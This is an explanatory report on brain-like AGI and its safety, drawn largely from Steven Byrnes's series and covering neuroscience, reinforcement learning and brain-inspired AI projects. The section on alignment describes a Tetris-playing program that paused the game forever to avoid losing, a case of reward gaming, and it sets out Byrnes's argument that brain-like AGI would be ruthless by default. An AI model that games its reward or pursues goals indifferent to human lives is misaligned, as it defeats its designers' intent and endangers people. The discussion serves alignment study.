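# Brain-like artificial general intelligence and whether it would be safe

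## What brain-like AGI is and what the disagreement is about

Brain-like artificial general intelligence, or brain-like AGI, is hypothetical AI that would work by the same principles of learning and cognition as the human brain, without copying any person's brain. Nobody has built it, though a few computational neuroscientists, including Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and Randall O'Reilly, have openly set out to invent AGI. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a fifteen-part series by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the fullest account of what such a system would be like and what could go wrong with it. Byrnes first published the series in early 2022 and last revised it in January 2026. Much of the vocabulary comes from him, as do many of the disputed claims.

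In the opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes describes AGI as an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done, using language, science and technology, roughly as adults and whole human societies can. "General" doesn't mean able to solve every problem, which no algorithm could. Humans didn't evolve an ability to reach the moon, as birds evolved an ability to build nests, but they got there by inventing what they lacked. Byrnes declines to say exactly where AGI begins. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his announcement of the latest revision, he says that an AI would be well past that point if it could found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human intervention. He judged the language models of that time to be nowhere near this. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25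 years, but says it might take more or less time.

### What counts as brain-like

Byrnes considers a scenario in which researchers write code that uses the ingredients that give humans general intelligence, and the code then does the same kinds of intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. They might reverse-engineer the brain or reinvent its techniques independently; the difference doesn't matter for his purposes. He compares this to the guesses someone in 1870 might have made about how humans would fly. "Like birds" would have been partly right, since the Wright brothers studied large soaring birds closely, but they left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships also had.

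Brain-like AGI differs from whole brain emulation, which would record one person's brain in enough detail to run it as software, presumably with that person's memories and character. A brain-like AGI would start without memories and would probably lack many of the brain's parts. Some highly intelligent people have had no sense of smell from birth, or no use of their limbs. Others hold down jobs without a cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, or without one of the brain's hemispheres. Byrnes expects engineers to leave out whatever they can, if only to make their work easier. They also would not need to understand everything a brain has learned. In *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, his summary of the original series, Byrnes compares the knowledge they would need to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which he calls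 dramatically easier than understanding the brain outright.

Byrnes means AGI that uses the brain's high-level algorithms, which could run on ordinary chips, just as the same program can run on different processors. It would not have to imitate the brain's cells either. Some engineers do build "neuromorphic" chips that imitate the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that biological neurons send. But in an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes saw no sign that such hardware would matter for AGI, and thought most people working on it wanted to make low-power sensors. The same essay separates two opinions that people often hold together, that brain-like AGI is likely and that it would be better for humanity than other kinds. He leaned towards the first and was undecided on the second.

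Byrnes assumes that brain-like AGI will come from something close to an ordinary machine-learning project, in which people write the learning algorithm, run it, and let it build up perhaps trillions of adjustable numbers from experience. The human-written code is roughly like the genome, and running it is roughly like a lifetime. Developers don't have to imitate the brain's evolution with an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate programs, keeps the best, varies them and repeats.

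The definition of brain-like AGI leaves out goals, which is the point people most often miss. An AI could learn and reason as humans do without wanting anything that any human has ever wanted. The same learning algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on what its programmers reward and what data they give it. Byrnes expects "radically nonhuman motivations" from brain-like AGI unless people work to prevent them. He also leaves consciousness out of the definition, and none of his technical argument depends on it.

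Byrnes makes a set of claims about the algorithms behind human intelligence and calls any AGI with those properties brain-like. His definition therefore depends on neuroscience, some of which is in dispute, and he is fairly open about this weakness. If he is wrong about the brain, engineers could copy it faithfully and build something his arguments do not cover.

### Learning from reward, with a bowl of soup

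The closest existing method in computer science to brain-like AGI is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would differ from every known algorithm but would have much in common with this one in the ways that matter for safety.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from signals of how good a result was, so that whatever led to a good result becomes more likely next time. For example, a hungry woman who tries a new noodle shop and finds the soup delicious is more likely to go back. The reward function is the rule that does the scoring, in this case the rule that makes hot salty broth pleasant to a hungry person and less so to a full one. She neither chose nor learned that rule. In people, such rules are innate drives, which make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. In an AI, programmers write the reward function and can put whatever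 they like into it.

She also forms expectations. Suppose she had expected little of the soup, 2 on some scale, and it turned out to be worth 10. A learning system corrects its estimates by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + fraction × (reward + estimate for what comes next − old estimate)

If the fraction is one half and no further reward follows the soup, her estimate for "a bowl in front of me" rises from 2 to 6. A week later she spots the shop's red sign from across the street. The sign itself gives no reward, and its estimate starts at 0, but it rises to 3 because a bowl now valued at 6 comes next. Computer scientists call this temporal-difference learning. After enough visits, the sign, the bus that goes there and even the idea of going all take on some of the soup's appeal. These estimates of future reward make up the value function. Unlike the reward function,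 it is learned from experience and can be wrong. If the cook leaves, for example, she will still find the sign attractive until a few bad bowls lower her estimate.

Meanwhile she has learned that the number 12 bus passes the shop, that rain slows the bus, and that the kitchen closes at nine. These facts are part of her world model, the learned knowledge of how things work that she uses to predict what will happen. It doesn't include judgments about which outcomes are good. It also has no labels, so no one could look inside her brain and find an entry marked "noodle shop". The same would be true of an AI's world model.

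Planning combines the two kinds of learning. At half past eight on a wet night, she thinks of taking the bus, expects to find the door locked, and loses interest. Then she thinks of cycling, expects a wet coat and a hot bowl of soup, and goes to find her bicycle. She has never cycled there, but her world model predicted the outcome and her value function rated it, so she didn't need trial and error. The part of her that thinks of the bus and the bicycle and chooses between them is called the *actor*, and the value function, which rates each idea, is called the *critic*. When the soup arrives, the reward trains both, so the critic rates wet-night cycling more highly and the actor becomes more likely to think of it.

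Byrnes illustrates the need for reward with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model. He writes that if its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever.

MuZero has a learned model, a critic and a planner, but it is still far from thinking like the woman with the bicycle. Byrnes thinks today's popular algorithms mostly or totally lack the ability to form a thought such as "I'm going to the shop", which combines an immediate action, a forecast of the next few minutes, a longer-term forecast and a plan that can change if the street is closed.

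### Where these jobs sit in the brain

Four parts of the brain matter for what follows. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles perception, language and deliberate thought. In Byrnes's account, it also holds the world model and performs most of the actor's functions. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in *Asterisk* magazine, compares the cortex to an untrained neural network, equally able to learn driving or language. The striatum lies deep beneath the cortex and is closely connected to it. In Byrnes's account, it acts as the critic, learning to guess how good or bad the current thought will turn out to be.

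The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones, and plays a part in sex, parenting and aggression. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and many reflexes, and has sensory circuits separate from those of the cortex. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, Byrnes places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. He places the cortex and striatum in the learning subsystem.

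### How a language model is made

The AI systems in wide use today are built differently. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that start as random values. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of human-written text and adjust the parameters so that it better predicts the next fragment of a word. This report calls this imitative learning, because a system that predicts what a person would write next can also write it. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers. Developers commonly train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its score as a reward. The model then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that have to pass tests. Developers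 usually freeze the parameters before release, whereas a brain keeps changing as long as it is in use, which researchers call continual learning.

Both designs therefore use reinforcement learning, but Byrnes argues that they differ in where their ability comes from. He says language models get theirs overwhelmingly from imitation, and he draws conclusions about safety from this that other researchers contest.

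### What "alignment" means

Byrnes calls an AI aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended. His tenth post, *The technical alignment problem*, defines the problem as building such an AGI through the right code, training environment and so on. The definition leaves open which motivations are the right ones. An AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell is aligned if that is what its designers intended.

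Other researchers include a specific aim in their definition of "aligned." In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition concerns motives, not competence. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake, but it is still aligned if it was trying to please. Some researchers want the AI to share its supervisor's values, or those of humanity as a whole. Byrnes stays neutral among these aims because he considers the choice an open question.

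Because the definition is neutral, an "aligned" AGI is not necessarily safe. An AGI that wants what a murderous designer intended it to want would meet the definition. Byrnes treats this as a real but separate problem.

Alignment can fail in two ways in this kind of design. The first, specification gaming, occurs when the reward function doesn't capture what the designers meant. For example, a program learning to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The second, goal misgeneralization, occurs when the reward function is sound but the agent's learned goals depart from it in new situations. A mild human example is the woman who still heads for the red sign after the cook has left.

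### The three views and what divides them

Byrnes holds that brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default, because nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make it care whether people live or die. Hawkins shares much of Byrnes's picture of the brain but denies that AGI poses a risk of catastrophic accidents. Those on his side argue that such a machine would have only the drives its engineers gave it, so well-chosen drives would make it safe. A third group expects language models and their direct descendants to reach general AI first, too soon for any brain-based program to matter.

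The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions:

- Does the cortex run one general learning algorithm, or does it rely on a good deal of inborn structure?
- How much computing power would brain-like AGI need, and how suddenly could it arrive?
- How do the innate drives behind compassion, guilt and the wish for approval work in the brain?
- Would an AGI with copies of those drives be trustworthy?
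- Could people read such a system's thoughts well enough to catch a bad plan?
- Would it be harder to align than a language model?
- Should researchers publish what they learn about the brain's algorithms, if the same findings could help someone build AGI before anyone can make it safe?

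## The brain as a learning system steered by inborn drives

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, whose structures do nothing useful for the animal until they have learned something, and a steering subsystem, which is the rest. A memory for faces is part of the learning subsystem because a newborn has no faces to remember. The circuit that raises goosebumps in the cold is useful before any learning, so it is part of the steering subsystem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series, he estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

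### What falls on each side

The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes defines the cortex broadly to include the hippocampus, which stores memories of events, and part of the amygdala. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum makes up roughly another 10%. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few small structures, such as the habenula and the pineal gland. The thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, doesn't fit neatly into either subsystem. In 2022 Byrnes counted the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, as part of the learning subsystem, but by mid-2024 he had moved parts of it to the steering subsystem. He expects other small exceptions to this division.

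A cortex that learns from scratch isn't a blank slate, because it starts with learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns. It would still count as learning from scratch if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though Byrnes doubts that it does this. The steering subsystem can also change during life. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus grows stronger each time the mouse wins a fight, which makes the mouse more aggressive afterwards. Byrnes still counts this circuit as part of the steering subsystem because it keeps something like a running tally, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts a great many numbers and builds up knowledge.

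A mouse's escape reflex shows why the line is drawn here. The mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, which usually means a bird is diving. The reflex requires an inborn connection between a detector for that shape and the muscles for running. The visual cortex can't supply the detector because, although it may well learn the pattern, it would do so in different neurons in every mouse, and no gene could specify which ones to connect. The brainstem therefore has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, with the detector already in place. Taste and smell also have two systems each. The neuroscientist David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats this duplication as a prime example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees, and says in *Two subsystems* that he would build both kinds of sensory processing into an AGI.

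People care about debt, popularity and soy sauce, but no inborn circuit contains those concepts. The cortex learns them, in neurons that nobody could have picked out beforehand. If all the brain's rewards come from the steering subsystem, it must have some way to respond to concepts it doesn't contain, and most of the model is an attempt to explain how.

### From a thought to a decision

Byrnes proposes that the brain has a set of learned circuits, which he calls thought assessors. Each one takes activity in the cortex as input and predicts a single signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one that triggers salivation, goosebumps, tears or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. He supposes there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby parts of the amygdala. One kind predicts *valence*, the brain's overall judgment of whether the current thought is worth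 pursuing. This kind corresponds to the critic, or value function, in reinforcement learning.

For example, when a man sitting downstairs feels cold, his cortex might settle on the thought of going up to put on a sweater. The thought has to fit what he sees and knows. He can't believe he is looking at a cat on his desk if the desk is empty, although he can imagine one there. The assessors then produce a list of predictions about the thought, including warmth soon, no pain, and a mildly positive valence. Byrnes calls this list a scorecard. It has the same categories for every thought, so inborn circuits can use it without containing any concept of a sweater.

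The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as temperature, pain and hunger. For each entry, it either defers to the prediction, passing it through as if it were the truth, or overrides it with a value of its own. It can defer on valence while overriding on goosebumps. If the final valence is good, the thought persists and the man gets up. If it is bad, the cortex drops the thought and comes up with another. The final signals also go back to the assessors as the correct answers, and each assessor adjusts itself to come closer next time.

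During the half-minute he spends climbing the stairs, nothing has warmed him yet, so the steering subsystem has no evidence either way. It defers to the positive prediction, which keeps him climbing. Once the sweater is on, inborn circuits that respond to warmth and soft fabric override the prediction with actual pleasure.

The steering subsystem can override a learned valence before anything touches the body. Rats learn to dread a signal that comes before a squirt of extremely salty water, but when experimenters deprived such rats of salt for the first time, the rats went eagerly towards the signal. Its learned valence should still have been bad. Byrnes proposes that a separate assessor was predicting the taste of salt, and that the steering subsystem overrode the bad valence based on that prediction because the body was short of salt.

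Byrnes reads a story from the psychiatrist David Burns in the same way. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a drama teacher had him stand on top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, then the fear vanished and didn't come back. In Byrnes's reading, nothing changed on the ladder, so the assessors kept predicting terror and the steering subsystem kept deferring to them. Eventually an inborn circuit cut the alarm short because nothing was happening, and the mismatch retrained the assessors. The model fits the story well, but one anecdote explained after the fact is weak evidence for it.

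### The arithmetic, and how it guides a plan

Suppose the man's valence assessor first gave "get the sweater" a value of 0.2, that wearing the sweater is worth 1, and that the assessor corrects a tenth of its error each time. Then:

new value = 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28

The next cold evening raises the value to 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.352, and after twenty such evenings it is about 0.90. A small learning rate makes this slow, but it also keeps one lucky or unlucky evening from changing the value too much.

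While the steering subsystem defers, the assessor receives its own output as the correct answer. If its guess stays at 0.2 throughout the climb, the error is 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0, so the assessor learns nothing. If the climber hears halfway up that someone has borrowed the sweater, the assessor's guess drops, and temporal-difference learning lowers the earlier guess too.

In standard reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the sum of all the rewards expected to follow, usually with later ones counting for less. Byrnes thinks the brain comes closer to predicting only the next override, whenever it arrives, because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He is not firmly committed to this view, and thinks his overall account would still hold if it is wrong.

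A more serious difficulty is that, in textbook versions, credit for a good result moves back only one small step with each attempt. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, someone would have to take about ten million holidays before learning to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that thoughts last longer than steps. "I'm getting the sweater" is active in the man's cortex both at the foot of the stairs and when he pulls the sweater over his head, so the correction at the end applies directly to the thought that prompted him to go.

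The prediction can now guide a plan. A week after the first evening, he is cold again. He thinks of fetching the sweater from upstairs, which his assessor now rates at 0.28, and of staying on the sofa under a blanket, which it rates at 0.25. He goes upstairs, though he would have chosen the blanket when the sweater was rated at 0.2. Byrnes thinks he considers the two ideas in turn, because each takes up much of the cortex, and drops the lower-rated one. Johnson and Redish (2007) found a similar pattern in rats at a fork in a maze, where activity in the hippocampus represented places ahead along one path and then the other.

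Byrnes compares the two subsystems to two gears in a single machine, rather than a clever self struggling with a stupid one. The cortex can't keep hold of a thought that gets a bad valence, and the steering subsystem does not plan. Someone could even think "I will have surgery to alter my own steering subsystem", and if the assessors connect that thought with enough good things, the steering subsystem will give it a good valence. Byrnes does not see this as one subsystem outwitting the other.

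### Where the idea came from

This model derives mainly from a proposal by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. They suggested that the brain has many cost functions, which are measures of error that a learning system works to reduce, and that these differ between regions and change as a child grows. Most neural networks at the time had one simple cost function for the whole network. They argued that even a powerful general-purpose learner would not necessarily learn the particular things an animal needs, in the order it needs them. They proposed that evolution solved this problem with a sequence of cost functions, each preparing the brain for the next.

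One of their examples is learning to recognize faces. A region might first train on a crude inborn rule that any two dots above a line make a face, and later, with better training data, learn to tell expressions apart. Another is the duckling, which stores a template of its parent and uses it to set goals that help it learn other things, such as foraging. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) had earlier built a fairly detailed computer model of such a chain. The model starts with an inborn detector for one thing making another move, which it uses to learn what hands look like. It then learns to tell where people are looking, using the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands.

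Unlike Byrnes, Marblestone and colleagues did not divide the brain in two. In their account, genes and learning together specify the modules that compute the cost functions, and learning takes place within a good deal of specialized structure, including separate systems for memory and for routing information. At the end of their paper, they asked whether evolution had kept the cost functions separate from the machinery that reduces them. In Byrnes's model they are separate, with an anatomical boundary between them.

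The closest match Byrnes has found for his boundary is in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms. They separate "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" domains of the brain, and by his account they put the border in much the same place. He has minor complaints about their wording and regrets that the book got so little attention.

Adam Marblestone, the lead author of the 2016 paper, has since taken up Byrnes's version. In an Asterisk essay, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered two of the ingredients of learning, network designs and rules for correcting errors, but have hardly explored which training signals to use. He thinks neuroscience can still surprise them about those signals. In his later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the title of the opening segment places the brain's "secret sauce" in its reward functions, not its architecture.

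The essay also cites evidence for the model. A 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had specified those regions in detail and left the cortex comparatively generic, though a count of cell types can't show that the cortex starts out without useful content. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signaling to its own compartment of the fly's learning center, so at least one kind of brain trains many small predictors separately.

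Songbirds are the most telling case. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. When it sings to a possible mate, this feedback stops. The reward therefore depends on what the bird has learned and what it is doing at the time. Thought assessors are supposed to make this kind of reward possible. Marblestone still calls the theory far from validated in its details. Byrnes thinks the anatomy fits the assessors for bodily reactions, but admits that he has no solid evidence either way.

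### The trouble with two-part brains

Neuroscientists have good reason to be wary of theories that divide the brain into an instinctive part and an intelligent one. In the 1960s and 1970s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the "triune brain", in which early mammals added an emotional layer to a reptilian core and a rational layer, the neocortex, came later. Specialists have abandoned this theory, though it is still common in popular psychology. Grouping the brain's parts this way makes little sense given what they do or how they develop in the embryo. The layers also did not evolve one after another. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek explained in 2019 that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three.

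Byrnes calls the triune theory rubbish but admits that his own resembles it. Hawkins and George, whose theory also has two parts, still use the terms "old brain" and "new brain", which Byrnes thinks they should drop. In his version both subsystems are ancient, and in the first vertebrates a simple brainstem and hypothalamus steered a simple learning system. He suspects that the arrangement is older still, because the fly's learning center may share an origin with our cortex, though he says he is no expert on the worm-like common ancestor this would require.

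On this account, the telencephalon did change in size. It is mostly cortex and striatum, and it makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Byrnes concludes that flexible, intelligent behavior requires a very large learning subsystem. The parrots support his conclusion because they evolved both traits despite being only distantly related to humans.

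This is a good answer to the evolutionary complaint, because the model doesn't depend on which part evolved first. It answers a complaint about function less well, because brain structures work in loops, and the loops in Byrnes's own model run from the cortex through the striatum to the brainstem and back. In a comment under *Two subsystems*, he concedes that when a connection from one side to the other does something important, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which side the circuit belongs to. Li and colleagues (2020) also found output neurons in the fly's learning center that take in signals from elsewhere in the brain, and Byrnes has suggested that these might combine inborn and learned control in one cell. He thinks his main conclusions would still hold if so, and they probably would, but the border between the two sides would be less sharp than the percentages suggest.

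Other researchers reject the boundary outright. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains specialized inborn modules. Describing evolution as "pretraining" for the brain also implies that the cortex starts with something useful. Who is right depends partly on how alike the regions of the cortex are. If these critics are right, inborn content could exist on both sides of Byrnes's line, and it would be much harder to tell which part of a person's character came from the drives.

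### Whether the wish for justice is inborn

The most ambitious claim in the model is that every human motive traces back to innate drives, including the ones people are proudest of. If so, a hunger striker's wish for freedom comes from innate drives just as the wish to eat does. Most people would say that only the wish to eat is a bodily urge, and that the wish for freedom comes from reason or the striker's better self. Hawkins describes people in roughly this way. Byrnes points out that in *A Thousand Brains* Hawkins first writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values by itself, but later identifies "we" with that model and describes it as hoping for a better future that the old brain could ruin. These descriptions conflict, because a model without goals or values can't hope for anything.

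Byrnes asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. One can ask "why" again about any reason the striker gives, and the questions can only stop at something that simply feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks that feeling must come from an innate drive.

The questions do have to stop somewhere, but they could stop at something learned. The woman who came to like the noodle shop's red sign may have no further reason for liking it. Byrnes needs a claim about causes, that the sign got its appeal from the soup and the soup got its appeal from an inborn liking for hot, salty food. The example of MuZero supports this causal claim. Planning passes value from ends to means, so if MuZero's reward is always zero, its critic learns that every plan is worth zero. It then has no basis for preferring one plan to another, and MuZero's moves stay random.

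MuZero is only one kind of program, and the cortex also learns by predicting what it will see and hear. A reader of *Two subsystems* asked whether curiosity might come from the cortex itself, as a drive to reduce prediction errors. Byrnes replied that learning from errors is different from wanting fewer of them. People seek out novelty, and they don't spend their days in dark rooms, where nothing would surprise them. He allowed that there might be some such motive alongside others, and that the reward calculation uses signals from the cortex. But he prefers to count the circuits that turn those signals into reward as part of the steering subsystem. If he always counts them that way, the claim that all motives come from the steering subsystem becomes partly true by definition. That still leaves the substantial claim that some inborn rule, wherever it is, has to determine what counts as good.

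Language models pose a different problem for the MuZero argument. They receive no reward for good or bad results in pretraining, yet afterwards they can write a stirring speech about justice and keep arguing for it. Byrnes thinks they are too different from brain-like AGI for us to learn much from the comparison. He may be right about the brain, but language models still show that a system can acquire behavior that looks motivated by copying people who have motives.

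Byrnes also appeals to David Hume's principle that no set of statements about what *is* the case yields a conclusion about what *ought* to be. A cortex that only predicts sensory input learns only what is the case, so on Byrnes's view it could never arrive at an "ought" by itself. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's principle. Even those who do might object to this use of it, because Hume was writing about logical inference, and desires can change without it, as when a blow to the head alters what someone wants. Kantian philosophers would go further and say that recognizing a duty can move a person to act without any prior desire.

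Byrnes has some informal evidence against that last view. High-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about honor and fairness correctly without feeling any pull to act on the answers, so understanding justice evidently isn't enough to make a person want it. He bases this partly on having known a couple of them well. He takes no side on whether there are moral facts. He claims that an agent with no drive to act ethically won't do so, however intelligent it is, except when it happens to be useful.

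If a hunger striker's desires for food and freedom both come from innate drives, why does only the desire for freedom lead to planning, such as making a public vow and emptying the refrigerator? Byrnes's explanation is that such plans require people to think about themselves, which readily brings to mind how they look to others. Pride and shame therefore influence long-term plans, while hunger mostly matters at mealtimes. The idea is appealing, and researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting and sociability as well as for aggression. But nobody has traced the path from cells like those to a person's willingness to starve rather than give in.

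## Projects that have tried to build general AI from the brain

Nearly every project that has tried to build general AI from the brain has copied part of the learning subsystem. Some used only what psychologists know about memory and attention, while others modeled individual neurons. Few have done much to model innate drives beyond adding a numerical reward.

### From psychology to simulated tissue

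The oldest attempts are cognitive architectures, programs with a fixed set of memories and processes meant to serve for any task. Researchers then fill them with knowledge. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began one called Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It runs on if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, it works on that choice as a separate problem and stores the answer as a new rule. In 1997 Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large US military exercise.

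John Anderson's ACT-R, from the same university, applies about one rule every twentieth of a second. Anderson matched its modules to brain regions and tested its predictions against brain scans. The work also led to tutoring software for school algebra. Stan Franklin's LIDA, at the University of Memphis, is based on psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that many unconscious processes compete to broadcast their contents to the rest of the mind. An earlier version negotiated new postings with US Navy sailors by email.

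Researchers still use these architectures, mostly to model human thinking. None of them learned about the world from raw sights and sounds, so programmers still had to do most of the work of adding a new subject.

Randall O'Reilly's Leabra, which he began in the 1990s, is closer to the brain. Standard neural networks learn by sending error signals backwards through every layer, and it is hard to see how real neurons could do that. A Leabra network first settles into an expectation and then sees what actually happens. Each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends in those two phases:

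change = learning rate × (sender × receiver after the outcome − sender × receiver during the expectation)

Suppose the sending neuron is fully active in both phases and the receiving neuron goes from 0.3 to 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection grows by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. O'Reilly and Michael Frank used this approach to model how the striatum and nearby regions control what the front of the cortex holds in memory. Their network learned to remember the last digit seen while looking for pairs of letters. O'Reilly's group also modeled the circuits that turn food or pain into dopamine signals, so of the early projects Leabra came closest to covering both halves of the brain, though its demonstrations were limited to laboratory-scale tasks.

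Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo tried to build a single brain model that could do many different tasks. Their model Spaun, which they described in *Science* in 2012, had 2.5 million simulated neurons, an eye that saw small images and an arm that wrote its answers. It did eight tasks without any change to its program, including copying a handwritten digit, recalling a list and completing a pattern like those in intelligence tests. But the engineers had worked out nearly all of its connections in advance, and it learned only in a simple gambling task, so it is almost the opposite of what Byrnes calls learning from scratch.

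Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which ran in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024, tried to reproduce brain tissue in simulation. In 2015 his team published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million connections. Its activity resembled that of living tissue in several ways, but it didn't learn to do anything. Markram had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project with this as its original goal. The project cost roughly €600 million over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter that the plan was too narrow and badly run. The project changed its leadership and turned to building shared databases and computing tools. The accuracy of this kind of simulation is limited by the measurements used to build it, and nobody had measured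 most of what was needed to simulate a working brain.

### The cortex as a recipe

Jeff Hawkins instead looked for a principle that would let him leave out most of the biology. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, on the theory that the cortex constantly predicts its next input. In Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory, a simulated neuron that recognizes the current context gets ready to fire. If the expected input arrives, the ready neurons fire first and keep their neighbors from firing. If something unexpected arrives, no neuron is ready and the whole group fires, so the network's activity shows how unexpected the input was. This made the network useful for spotting odd readings from computer servers. It did well on Numenta's own benchmark for such problems but never rivaled deep learning on images or language.

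George left to co-found Vicarious in 2010. Its vision system treated an object's outline separately from its surface and used feedback from higher levels to work out which edges belonged together, as the visual cortex seems to do. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, he and his colleagues reported that it solved 66.6% of the distorted-text puzzles, or CAPTCHAs, in Google's reCAPTCHA system. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA system broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Vicarious's system had learned from far fewer examples than competing deep-learning systems needed. The company then turned to industrial robots, and in 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it for about $100 million. The robotics business went to an Alphabet subsidiary, and George and other researchers went to DeepMind.

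DeepMind itself started out close to neuroscience. Its 2013 program for playing Atari games learned partly by replaying stored experience, as the hippocampus does, and from errors in predicted reward, as dopamine neurons seem to. Marblestone, in *Asterisk*, calls this perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI. He writes that by about 2020 many researchers had accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple methods with enormous computing power beat hand-crafted detail. The transformer, the network design behind language models, owes little to the brain. Numenta also turned to transformers. When it split in January 2025, the company kept its work on making them run faster, and a new nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, took over Hawkins's plan to build intelligence from the cortex, with seven full-time employees and a director, Viviane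 Clay. Nellis reported the Gates Foundation's support for the work in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*.

### Monty and the 77 household objects

The project's theory is about cortical columns, small units that repeat across the cortex. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle thought they all did the same basic job. Hawkins proposes that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking where on the object its patch of retina or fingertip is sensing. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) turned this into a design in *The Thousand Brains Project*, with software "learning modules" acting as columns. They named the first version Monty, after Mountcastle.

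Monty sees a mug through a small window and keeps only what lies at the center: a position in space, the tilt and curvature of the surface, and the color. As the window moves, a learning module stores each observation at a point in a coordinate system belonging to the mug. To recognize an object later, the module keeps many guesses going at once. Each guess consists of an object, a rotation, and a position on that object. Every movement updates all the positions:

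new position on the object = old position + movement, turned to fit the guessed rotation

The module then checks its stored model near the new position. A matching surface adds evidence for the guess, and a mismatch in shape takes some away. A mismatch in color can't count against the guess, so Monty can still recognize a blue banana. If Monty has seen only a curved wall and can't tell a mug from a soup can, it finds the point on its model of the mug farthest from anything on its model of the can. That point is on the handle, so Monty looks there. Several modules can also compare guesses, which reduces the number of movements needed but leaves accuracy about the same.

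Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published the first measurements of Monty's performance in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). They trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, showing it each one from 14 angles and telling it the object's name and orientation. Monty then named 98.6% of the objects correctly from those same angles. Its accuracy was 88.1% with noisy input and rotations it had never seen, and 73.1% when the researchers also made every object the same blue.

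The researchers compared Monty with a vision transformer, a common kind of image-recognition network. After one view of each object, Monty got about 50% right and a transformer trained from scratch got about 30%, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A transformer already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their orientation. The researchers then taught both systems one object at a time. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly over all 77 objects, while the transformer kept overwriting what it had learned.

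These are real strengths, and Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI must have one of them, continual learning. But some of the comparisons overstate Monty's advantage. Leadholm and colleagues calculate that Monty needed about 528 million times less computation for training than the pretrained transformer, but most of the transformer's computation went into learning more than 21,000 categories of image, while Monty has learned 77 objects. Monty's resistance to forgetting also comes partly from giving every object its own coordinate system, so that learning about a fork can't disturb what it has learned about a mug. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty is still much smaller, with about 4 million stored numbers against the transformer's 86 million. But the computation Monty needs to recognize an object currently grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, which would be a serious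 problem for a system with as much knowledge as a human.

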